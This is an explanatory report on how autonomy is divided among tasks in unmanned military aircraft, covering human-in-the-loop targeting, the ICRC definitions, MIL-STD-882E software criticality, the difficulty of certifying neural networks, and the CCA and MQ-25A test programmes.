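# Autonomy by task in unmanned military aircraft: flying, refuelling, targeting and who decides

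## What an unmanned aircraft decides during a mission

An unmanned military aircraft flies with no one on board and does work such as watching an area, refuelling other aircraft or attacking targets. People still have a part in every flight. They may steer by radio from a ground station, load a route before take-off, or send short orders from the cockpit of a nearby fighter, and software does whatever they leave to it. One flight, or sortie, contains many separate jobs, and designers can hand each of them to software to a different degree. Autonomy is therefore not a single property of the whole aircraft, though people often speak of it that way.

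Autonomy here means a system's ability to carry out one such job, or task, by choosing its own actions within set limits, without a person's input at each step. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, similarly defines it as a capability that lets "a particular action of a system" be automatic or, within programmed boundaries, self-governing. A decision is any point in the sortie where a person or a program determines which of several possible things happens next. Software that turns an aircraft left to avoid another makes a decision in this sense, but it only selects from options that engineers gave it and does not assess whether the flight is worth making.

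### One sortie, task by task

Suppose an unmanned jet is to fly with crewed fighters against an air-defence site. It first taxis along the right path across the airfield, stopping if a fuel truck is in the way. After takeoff, it follows a route that somebody planned beforehand, usually a series of map positions called waypoints. The remaining decision during the flight is whether to leave that route when a storm or an unexpected radar lies across it.

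An unmanned aircraft must also keep clear of other aircraft throughout the mission. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen commands the unit that is working out how to use the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), unmanned jets that fly with crewed fighters. In the Air & Space Forces Association's panel discussion *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), he described a strike force of 150 aircraft in which everyone has to trust that the unmanned ones will stay in their own block of airspace, keep a safe distance, and not stray into another block on the way home.

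On a long sortie, an unmanned aircraft may need to refuel from a tanker. It has to approach the tanker, make contact, hold its position while the fuel flows, and back away at once if something goes wrong.

Different tasks begin near the target. A person or a machine points the sensors, and pointing them at one valley leaves the next one unseen. The next task is to identify the object in the image, which might be a radar vehicle or a lorry with a mast. The tasks after that are to decide whether to attack that particular object and, if so, to release the weapon. The aircraft then flies back and lands.

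A lost radio link can interrupt any of these tasks, so someone must decide in advance whether the aircraft will carry on, circle and wait, or return to base. An aircraft that flies itself keeps flying without the link, but a weapon release that needs a person's approval has to stop. In 2012, the Defense Science Board listed automatic return to base after a lost link as a proven function, along with automated take-off and landing, waypoint navigation and path planning. It complained that the services made too little use of these functions.

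Tests of the CCA prototypes show how differently one aircraft can treat two of its tasks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026), General Atomics has flown its YFQ-42A with "push-button" take-offs and landings, in which a person starts the manoeuvre and software does all of it. In a February 2026 test of more than four hours, an operator on the ground sent the same type of aircraft a series of commands, and software worked out how to carry them out. (The manufacturer's statement that it did so "with high accuracy" came without a figure.)

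The decision to release a weapon is handled differently. On 15 July 2026 the other prototype, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired a live air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's software received the target data and a human operator then authorised the shot, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors that relies on Air & Space Forces Magazine for its account of the event. Because the target existed only as data, the firing tested the chain of orders and the missile's release, but not the recognition of a real aircraft.

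### Four stages inside a task

Each task also divides into stages. The standard division comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which separates four: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Two tasks from the sortie break down as follows.

| Stage | Avoiding another aircraft | Attacking an air-defence radar |
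|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar and radio signals supply positions | Cameras and receivers scan an area |
| Analysing it | Software predicts whether two paths will cross | Software labels an object as a probable radar vehicle |
| Deciding | Climb, turn or carry on | Attack, look again or leave |
| Acting | The control surfaces move | The weapon leaves the aircraft |

Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ from one stage to the next. In the right-hand column, software might do all of the scanning and nearly all of the labelling, after which a person makes the choice and software handles the release. Calling that whole arrangement "manual" or "autonomous" would hide which tasks the person does and which the software does.

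Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-step scale for the deciding stage, and two neighbouring steps correspond to terms common in military writing. At the fifth step, which corresponds to a human in the loop, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At the sixth, which corresponds to a human on the loop, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. If the person does nothing, whether through distraction, confusion or a broken radio, the computer acts at the sixth step but not at the fifth.

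The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gives a similar account in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, where being on the loop means supervising a system with the ability to intervene and switch it off. In a paper for arms-control talks, the ICRC (2019) called these powers an absolute minimum for autonomous weapons and added that the design must allow timely and meaningful intervention. The second condition is harder to meet. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of a meeting of government and independent experts, discusses C-RAM, a system that defends bases by shooting down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A commander decides when to switch it on, watches it work and can switch it off. Participants asked whether it works too fast for anyone to step in. The speaker replied that it runs only for limited periods.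 This limits how long the risk lasts, but it gives the supervisor no more time to stop a single shot.

A person at the deciding stage can still depend heavily on software at the two stages before it. The operator who approves an attack on "a probable radar vehicle" has usually not searched the valley, and may be looking at one image that software picked out. "A human authorises the strike" therefore describes only one of the four stages. How much judgement the human exercises also depends on the other stages and on the time available.

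Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed criteria for choosing a level of automation. The first is the effect on the people who work with the system, since automation changes what they do and can leave them less aware of what is going on. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action come second. By these criteria, the same aircraft can reasonably have a high level of automation for one task and a low level for another.

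### Why one level for the whole aircraft misleads

In the 2000s, the US Department of Defense (DoD) paid for many studies that sorted whole systems into "levels of autonomy". The Defense Science Board reviewed them and advised the Department to drop the idea. Its main objection was that an aircraft performs several functions at once, some with a person in the loop and others without, so it can be at more than one level at the same time. A single number for the vehicle must therefore be either an average or the level of one function the author chose. The right division of work between person and aircraft also changes during a mission, as the surroundings grow more complex or the time to respond shrinks.

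The Board also complained that program managers had treated the levels as a ladder to climb, which drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It judged that the resulting designs provided specific functions but lacked overall resilience. It listed trade-offs that designers were making without noticing. For example, tuning software for well-understood situations gives more precise results there but makes the system more brittle elsewhere. The Board linked these unnoticed trade-offs to higher staffing costs and, in some more automated systems, to new kinds of failure that had led to friendly-fire deaths.

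Instead of levels, the Board suggested that designers examine a system from three sides: whose work the software supports (the operator of one vehicle, the leader of a team or the commander of the mission), how the division of work changes between phases of the mission, and what each improvement makes worse elsewhere. This takes more work than assigning a number, and the result is harder to put in a contract or a headline. The Board relied on a review of studies and on field experience, without an experiment comparing the two approaches, so its claim that levels lead to worse designs is a judgement. Its list of mature functions is also dated, because it stopped gathering information in October 2011. Its objection that a system can operate at several levels at once still applies, because it doesn't depend on any particular technology.

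The four-stage model avoids the objection to giving a whole vehicle one level of autonomy, because it assigns levels only to functions. The objection still applies to the language officials use. For example, the Air Force calls its new jets "semi-autonomous", which is true but gives readers almost no information about who identifies a target.

### The functions the Red Cross singles out

Designers care about every task, but the ICRC focuses on two, selecting targets and attacking them, which it calls the critical functions. In its 2016 report, selecting covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking covers using force to neutralise, damage or destroy it. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that does both without human intervention, even if its technology is crude. The definition depends on the role left to the human, so the machine's "degree of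 autonomy" is irrelevant. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) adds that autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target that a person has already defined, does not make a system an autonomous weapon.

The line falls there because of what the user knows. A person who picks a target and fires has a specific object in mind. Someone who activates a system that will strike whatever matches a general profile, such as a shape or a radar signature, cannot say in advance who or what will trigger the strike (ICRC, 2026), because that depends on what the sensors later detect. An autopilot that chooses its own path to a waypoint also leaves its user with uncertainties, but not about who or what will trigger a strike.

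Some of the experts at the 2016 meeting disagreed. One held that autonomy belongs to the complete weapon system, so that autonomy in particular functions need not make the weapon autonomous. Others thought the definition too broad to regulate with, because it takes in existing weapons that states regard as lawful. A different worry cuts against any attempt to treat movement as harmless. One speaker imagined a ground robot with strict limits on what it may attack and complete freedom in how it gets there, which then drives through a village and injures civilians on the way. The ICRC's line survives this example, since its purpose is to mark where questions about the use of force arise, but the example does show that tasks outside the line can still kill people. (The legal definitions come up again with weapon release.)

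### Five questions about stakes

What separates the tasks, then, is partly what a wrong decision costs. "Stakes" can mean several different things, and five questions keep them apart:

1. How severe is the harm?
2. Who bears it?
3. Can anyone undo the action?
4. How long is there to notice an error and correct it?
5. Can instruments measure success, or does success depend on a judgement about people and law?

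A bad landing can destroy the aircraft and might kill somebody on the airfield, but most of the loss falls on the air force that chose to fly. Until shortly before touchdown, the aircraft can usually climb away and try again, and its instruments compare height, speed and position with the intended values throughout the approach. Success is easy to measure by whether the aircraft is intact on the runway. Engineers can repeat the task many times and count the failures.

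A strike on a vehicle can kill or injure people, and if the vehicle was misidentified, they may have no part in the war. Nobody can reverse the explosion. An operator may have a few seconds to divert some types of weapon, but only if the operator notices the error, and a missile's instruments would show no fault if it hit the wrong lorry. Whether the attack was right depends on what the object was, who was near it and what the law allowed. The ICRC maintains that people must make that assessment for the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out, even where machines do some of the technical work. It adds that an enemy's jamming, hacking and deception make these machines less reliable in war than in peacetime.

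Severity alone would not have separated these two cases. ICRC's paper on robotics advises less tolerance for autonomy in "safety-critical tasks", meaning those that risk death, injury or damage to property, and this includes both landing and refuelling. The third and fifth questions separate the cases more clearly, because a landing can be aborted for most of its length and has a clear standard of success. The answers also depend on the circumstances in which a task is done. A missile shot at a drone over an empty range may well endanger fewer people than a landing beside a town.

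### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

The CCA programme divides the aircraft's software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy handles flying, navigation, take-off and landing. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, told the Air & Space Forces Association panel that flight autonomy is closely tied to safety-critical software. Mission autonomy turns a commander's tactical instruction into a plan and gives orders to the flight software. Jensen compared it to the pilot in the seat. In a demonstration with a crewed F-22 fighter and a stand-in for the CCA, the fighter's pilot entered instructions on a tablet, and a data link carried them to the mission software. Messages came back showing whether the aircraft was doing what the pilot had meant.

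A common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, connects the two halves. The government owns it, and every mission program has to comply with it, so that software from one company can run on another company's airframe. The U.S. Air Force announced in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* in February 2026 that RTX Collins's software was in testing on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44. Later that month, Helfrich said, an aircraft flew under Shield AI's program and switched to a second mission program in flight. The switch is good evidence that the connection works, but it shows little about how well either program would perform in combat.

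The boundary between the two halves is also less clear than their names suggest. Jensen's unit treats the mission software like a student pilot, first checking whether it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft. In a statement reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Shield AI credits its mission software with rerouting around no-fly zones and avoiding obstacles, which also sound like flying tasks. Keeping clear of other aircraft therefore depends on both halves, and a fault in the mission software may still matter for safety, even though engineers can swap that software freely.

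The Air Force buys its collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) and their mission software separately. Its June 2026 announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, calls this "software sold separately". General Atomics and Anduril won contracts to produce the aircraft, now designated FQ-42 and FQ-44 without the Y that marks a prototype. Six companies entered a six-year pool for mission software, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI) received money for the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives its operators a combat capability that meets their needs. In 2012 the Defense Science Board urged the services to separate autonomy software from the vehicle so that they could upgrade one without replacing the other.

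Production is moving quickly. The two aircraft first flew in August and October 2025, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. The Air Force did not disclose the value of the production contracts or how many of each type it will buy, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), but in June it spoke of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026). Trevithick's *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* (2026) reports that the following month General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it build FQ-42s faster.

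The software may change even faster. Jensen hopes that a crew who dislike something the aircraft did will be able to tell the supplier after landing and fly with a correction the next morning, though he admitted this could be some way off. The program choosing the aircraft's tactics would then differ from the one testers had watched the day before, even though the airframe was the same.

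## How much proof a task needs before software may do it

Somebody has to decide, based on the stakes of a task, how much analysis and testing the software needs and which official accepts the remaining risk. American military programmes usually do this with the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard engineers call MIL-STD-882E. For software, it combines the severity of the worst possible accident with how much control the software has before anyone can step in. These match two of the five questions about stakes, those on severity and time to correct an error. The method takes little account of the other three, and that causes more trouble for weapons than for flying.

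### What counts as an accident

The standard deals with mishaps, which are events that result in "unintentional death, injury, occupational illness", damage to property or damage to the environment, so a missile that destroys the radar its operator aimed at has not caused a mishap. The definition doesn't address a missile that destroys a lorry somebody mistook for the radar. The operator meant to fire, but nobody meant to kill the lorry's driver, so on a plain reading the death is unintentional and the strike is a mishap. An engineer who thinks mainly about hardware faults could easily leave it out of the analysis because the weapon worked.

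The Department amended the standard in September 2023 as part of a wider plan to reduce civilian harm. Hales (2023) lists the changes in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. One defines civilian harm, which covers the death or injury of civilians during hostilities. Another adds civilian-harm requirements to those that a programme should identify and write into its specifications. The plan gives a way to abort a weapon after launch as one example of a useful feature. Hales lists no changes to the definition of a mishap or to the software tables, so the amendment seems to have made civilian harm a design requirement without changing how the standard grades software.

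The amended version is still in use. The catalogue lists the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) as active and most current, and a safety supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May still refers to 882E. A joint working group has been looking for gaps in the standard since 2023, with a view to producing a revision F.

### Severity and control

Engineers first assign each possible mishap to one of four severity categories. Meeting any one criterion is enough.

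| Category | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

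The top category, Catastrophic, applies equally to one death, two hundred deaths, or the loss of an empty aircraft worth $10 million. A crash in the desert can therefore share a category with a collision that kills a tanker's crew. The table also doesn't distinguish between a soldier, a test pilot and a passer-by. Environmental damage has a separate scale, from irreversible and significant down to minimal.

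For hardware, engineers assess risk by combining a mishap's severity with its probability. In the example values in an appendix to the standard, a mishap is Frequent at a probability of one in ten or more, and Improbable below one in a million. Even an Improbable mishap carries a Medium risk if it is Catastrophic, and only complete elimination lowers that risk further.

These labels depend on the unit in which probability is measured, so any quoted level has to include its unit. The appendix allows engineers to count per flight hour, per missile firing or per lifetime of one item, among other units. If a single approach to a tanker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a collision, the probability is Occasional per approach. An aircraft that makes 500 such approaches in its life has about a 39% chance of at least one collision, which is Frequent per lifetime.

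For software, the standard replaces probability with the degree of control that the software exercises, divided into five categories. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data. Most programs are written for one application, so they lack the kind of failure record that engineers have compiled from thousands of similar bearings. Combining the control category with severity gives the software criticality index, where an index of 1 means the most work is required.

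| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of safe intervention before a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
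| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another controller must complete, or supplies critical information, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Supplies information for an operator's decision, where avoiding a mishap requires no action by the operator | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing relevant to safety and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

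"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than usual. Software that flies an entire route without human input belongs in category 2 if an independent mechanism has time to detect a fault and intervene.

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety-specific tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety.

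A programme can leave some of this work unfinished, but it must record the resulting risk. If it does not finish the tasks for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager must then document a decision either to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept a High risk. Unfinished work at index 2 counts as Serious, at index 3 as Medium and at index 4 as Low. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the system's users must also agree. Software at index 1 may be very safe once engineers have finished the work on it, because the index does not measure danger.

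### Steering beside a tanker, and suggesting a target

Suppose software steers an unmanned jet up behind a crewed tanker. A collision could kill the crew, so the severity is Catastrophic. If the aircraft are too close for anyone to react in time, the software belongs in category 1 and gets index 1.

Engineers might add an independent monitor that detects a dangerous approach and orders a breakaway, the emergency separation of the two aircraft. If the monitor has enough time to work, the steering software moves to category 2, but its index stays at 1 because categories 1 and 2 have the same index in the Catastrophic column. To reach index 2, another controller would have to complete each command, with several independent safeguards as backup, and the jet would then hardly be refuelling autonomously. The monitor is still worth having because it makes a collision less likely, but the steering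 software needs the full set of analyses either way. The monitor also needs scrutiny, since the standard's definition of a safety-critical item includes things that engineers install to mitigate a catastrophic hazard.

If both aircraft were unmanned and together worth less than $10 million, and nobody else were at risk, a collision would be Critical at worst. Adding the monitor would then change the index from 1 to 2, a less strict level.

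Software may scan images of a valley and suggest that one object is a radar vehicle, while an operator decides whether to attack. The severity is again Catastrophic, because people may die if the object is really a civilian lorry. But the software controls nothing, and a wrong suggestion causes no mishap unless the operator acts on it, which points to category 4. Catastrophic severity in that category gives index 3, so the programme must analyse the requirements and architecture and test the software in depth. The standard doesn't require it to examine the design or the code.

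So the software that might hit a tanker gets the full treatment, while software whose mistakes might kill just as many people gets less. This is reasonable on one assumption, which is that the operator will catch the error. Suppose that one suggestion in a hundred is wrong and the operator rejects nine out of ten wrong ones. Then one suggestion in a thousand leads to an attack on the wrong object. If a tired or hurried operator rejects only one wrong suggestion in ten, the rate is nine in a thousand, with exactly the same software. An operator who approves everything has in effect given the software the control that category 1 describes. (How often people do catch such errors is an empirical matter, and belongs with the evidence on supervision.)

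The standard's wording also leaves room to dispute category 4. That category refers to "safety-related" information, a term that elsewhere the standard uses only for mishaps of Marginal or Negligible severity. Information that could get somebody killed is "safety-critical", which is the term used in category 3 and would give index 2. But category 3 also requires several redundant, independent safeguards, and an operator who sees only the picture the software selected is barely one independent safeguard, let alone several. A cautious engineer could therefore argue that the tool deserves index 1 or 2. The standard lets programmes tailor its tables with formal approval, but it doesn't settle which index applies here.

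Two other parts of 882E also discourage relying on the operator. The first ranks safety measures, from removing the hazard by design down to signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, 882E advises against using only this last group, which would include an instruction to operators to check carefully. The second is an optional appendix for rating software defects. It rates a defect as Serious if only one working interlock or one human action remains between it and a catastrophe. When a single operator approves targets, that operator's decision is the only safeguard left after the software suggests a wrong one. A programme could therefore do everything that index 3 requires and later find a defect that the same standard rates as Serious.

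### Permission to fly

The 882E method applies to any military system, but aircraft must also pass an airworthiness assessment. The Department of the Air Force's policy directive *Airworthiness* (2025) defines an aircraft as airworthy if it can "safely attain, sustain, and complete flight" within approved limits. An airworthiness authority must approve the aircraft before its first Air Force flight. The office that supports this authority must be independent enough of the people buying and operating the aircraft to judge objectively. When a timely assessment isn't feasible, commanders may still fly missions if they take prudent steps to limit the risk.

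For much of the past decade the airworthiness criteria have come from MIL-HDBK-516C, a handbook issued in 2014. Engineers tailor it to their aircraft, so that each criterion has a standard to meet and a method for showing compliance. A US Air Force bulletin calls the result the certification basis. The engineers then write a compliance report, which points to the evidence and lists the hazards from any criteria the aircraft does not meet. An unmet criterion doesn't automatically ground the aircraft. *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process*, a set of briefing slides, shows the package ending with documents in which someone accepts the remaining risks, followed by the authorisation to fly.

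Airworthiness approval concerns safe flight and has little to do with target recognition. An approved unmanned jet could land perfectly every time and still be poor at telling a radar vehicle from a lorry. Evidence about the target-recognition software has to come from elsewhere, such as the legal review of the weapon.

### Why trained networks fit badly

Some tasks are hard to program by hand. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) lists seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path among the tasks that draw aviation towards machine learning. A neural network learns such a task from examples. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the network's answers match the examples well enough.

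Engineers developing conventional aviation software start with written requirements, for example, that the aircraft must stop closing on the tanker if it loses sight of the refuelling basket for half a second. They trace each requirement to a part of the design, then to particular lines of code, then to a test. They also trace back from the code to check that every line serves a requirement and none does anything unexpected.

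With a network, the chain breaks at the code. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and is much the same whether the network finds baskets or recognises faces. The behaviour depends on the weights, and nobody can point to the weights that implement the half-second rule. Checking that the tests have run every line of code, a standard measure of thoroughness, also loses most of its value, because a single image can run nearly all of it. This also weakens 882E's top index. The standard counts data as part of the software, so it covers the weights, but analysing the code would reveal very little about what the network will do.

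A neural network's behaviour also depends on its training data. If all the pictures of refuelling baskets were taken on clear afternoons, the network may fail at dusk, even though nobody wrote an instruction that causes the failure. When engineers add pictures taken at dusk and retrain the network, many or all of its weights can change, which can also change its answers in clear weather. They therefore have to recheck the whole network, whereas with an ordinary program they might recheck only the part they edited.

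The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an advisory to the offices that manage its aircraft, similarly concludes that such software typically does not meet all the verification expectations in the handbook's section on computers and software. Offices that want to use it for safety-critical functions may need special architectures and a tailored set of standards, and the advisory recommends consulting the airworthiness experts early. It groups neural networks with "non-deterministic algorithms", which is a little misleading, because a network that has stopped learning will normally give the same answer to the same image. Such a network is hard to verify because nobody can work out from the requirements how it will respond to a new image.

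### Rules for learned software in 2026

On the civil side, two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), compared existing aviation standards with the usual way of developing machine learning. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the report concluded that those standards are inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

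The committee is writing a new standard to fill the gap, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025, with a deadline in mid-September. Slides that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while the working group's page at EUROCAE had listed 31 December 2026. It is unclear whether the committee met the June date. Even after publication, regulators will decide what evidence they accept. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the American and European regulators, the FAA and EASA, as still developing guidance.

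Military guidance is growing too, though unevenly. Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* still listed the 2022 advisory among current documents in early 2026. The Air Force then published a new edition of the handbook, MIL-HDBK-516D, on 29 May. A short notice, *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026), describes a clearer layout that separates checks needed before flight testing from those needed before operations, but it does not mention machine learning. A programme that wants a neural network in a safety-critical function still has to agree tailored criteria with the airworthiness office, unless the new edition changed that requirement.

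Other guidance covers testing and safety management. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records a February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. The Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* announced a guide that sorts safety advice for unmanned systems into programme management, design and operation. In the Army, Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, outlined the aviation safety office's work on an adapted method, including capturing and curating the data that safety assessments will need. She attributed the hurry to pressure to field new capabilities quickly with limited resources.

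### How many tests would be enough

If engineers can't verify a network by reading it, they can test it, but removing doubt about rare failures takes far more tests than people tend to expect.

Say that software fails on any one trial with an unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent, so that one result has no influence on the next. The chance of a single success is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Now suppose that the software has passed all n trials. A high failure rate would make such a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

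(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The equation then becomes np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

Ten trials are too few for the approximation, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate after ten perfect dockings in a row. After a hundred trials without a failure, the bound is about 3%. To support a claim of no more than one failure in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure (2,995 by the exact formula). If one trial fails, they need roughly 4,700 in total.

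Showing a failure rate of one in ten million would take about 30 million trials without a failure. A test team making ten approaches a day would need more than 8,000 years. If each of the 500 aircraft the Air Force wants made one approach a day, the trials would still take about 164 years.

These figures are also optimistic, because real trials are rarely independent. Three thousand approaches behind the same tanker in good weather provide little evidence about how the software handles turbulence at night. Simulation can supply millions of trials, but the bound then applies to the simulated world, and any error in the model of the air or the camera recurs in every run. Software updates, such as the overnight corrections Jensen hopes for, also make earlier evidence less reliable. Engineers may be able to justify applying some of it to the new version if they know what changed, but that is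 hard to know for a retrained network.

The rule also assumes that testers can recognise a failure. They usually can after a landing or a docking. To test target recognition, they have to know what every object really was, and the objects have to resemble what the aircraft will meet in war, including vehicles that an enemy has deliberately disguised. Three thousand correct labels on a test range do not bound the error rate against an opponent who is trying to cause errors.

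A determined programme can still show by testing that a system fails no more than once in a thousand attempts, and tests also find faults that nobody thought to look for. But tests alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that people want near a crewed aircraft, so some of the confidence has to come from understanding the design. The analyses in 882E supply part of that understanding for conventional code but much less for a neural network, so engineers look for designs that limit the damage a network can do. One example is run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor takes over before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. Such a monitor can check the distance to a tanker, but not whether the object in a picture is a radar vehicle.

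## Flying, landing and avoiding collisions

Software has flown routes and landed aircraft for longer than it has done any other task in the sortie. An autopilot works mainly by comparing the measured height, heading and speed with the intended values many times a second, then moving the control surfaces and throttle to reduce the difference. Landing works the same way with tighter limits. On a standard three-degree approach, an aircraft one nautical mile from touchdown should be about 320 feet above the runway. If it is at 360 feet, the software steepens the descent a little.

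Landing on an aircraft carrier is harder than landing on a runway, because the deck moves and the aircraft has to catch a wire. The US Navy's experimental X-47B landed on a carrier twice in one day in July 2013. On a third approach it detected a fault in a navigation computer, broke off and flew to an airfield ashore. This counts in the software's favour, because breaking off a landing when something goes wrong is part of the task.

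### What the MQ-25A's pilots leave to the aircraft

The Navy's MQ-25A Stingray is an unmanned tanker meant to operate from carriers, and its first flights show the usual division of work between operators and aircraft. Its operators, called air vehicle pilots, plan the route and set the waypoints from a ground station, according to Boeing's *First US Navy MQ-25A Stingray completes test flight* (2026). After they give the command, the aircraft manages its own engine, guidance and flight controls. The pilots monitor its health and performance and can abort the flight or change the plan at any point. Boeing calls this having a human on the loop, which is accurate for flying because nobody approves each turn.

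On 25 April 2026, after its pilots pressed a few buttons, the MQ-25A taxied, took off, followed a predetermined plan over Illinois for about two hours and landed. The Navy had expected to fly it in 2025 but needed more ground tests and certifications first, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy conducts first test flight of MQ-25 tanker drone* (2026). The flight checked basic controls, engine performance and handling. The programme manager, Capt. Daniel Fucito, said it began a test programme to widen the range of speeds and manoeuvres and verify the mission systems, according to Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division's *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (2026).

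During the second flight, which Boeing reported on 10 July, the crew raised and lowered the landing gear, which changes the drag and balance that the autopilot must correct for. Before the flight, engineers had also loaded new software with changes to the vehicle management system and the mission computer (Heckert, 2026, *MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight*). The two flights therefore tested different versions of the software.

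As Boeing and the Navy describe them, neither flight included refuelling another aircraft, the job the MQ-25A was built for. An earlier prototype did the fuel-transfer tests. The MQ-25A did not land on a ship either, and in November, Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* (2026) still described its first visit to a carrier as something to prepare for. The flights support only the claim that the aircraft can follow a plan from a fixed runway in conditions its testers chose.

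### When the link fails

The pilots need a radio link to abort, and that link can be long. In a test the Navy announced in October 2026, a control station aboard USS Ronald Reagan took control of an MQ-25A more than 2,100 miles away, according to Seapower Magazine's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026). The aircraft had taken off from Illinois while the ship was in the Pacific, and low-orbit satellites connected the two, as Satam (2026) explains in *MQ-25A Stingray Remotely Controlled from USS Ronald Reagan*. The ship's antenna, the satellites or the aircraft's receiver could fail, and an enemy could jam the signal.

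An unmanned aircraft that loses its link follows a preset plan. Typically, the software waits some seconds for the signal to return, then directs the aircraft to a holding point, where it circles for a set time. If there is still no signal, the aircraft flies a stored route home and lands. The software carries out each step, but planners choose the waiting time, the holding point and the route before take-off, without knowing when the link will fail or what will be happening then.

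When a drone loses its control link and follows a stored route, a storm may have moved across that route, or the runway may have closed. If jamming cuts off four aircraft at once, all four may head for the same holding point and risk colliding unless planners gave each one a different height. Crews of nearby aircraft also need to know the plan, or they can't predict where the drone will turn.

The software that runs the plan can fail as well. In August 2010 a Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight from Maryland, and a software fault kept it from following the return procedure the Navy had chosen in advance. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control.

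### The crash of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026 a General Atomics YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's CCA prototypes, crashed shortly after take-off from the company's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. After a joint review, the company and the Air Force traced the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Engineers changed the software, and flights resumed on 20 May, Defense One (2026) reported.

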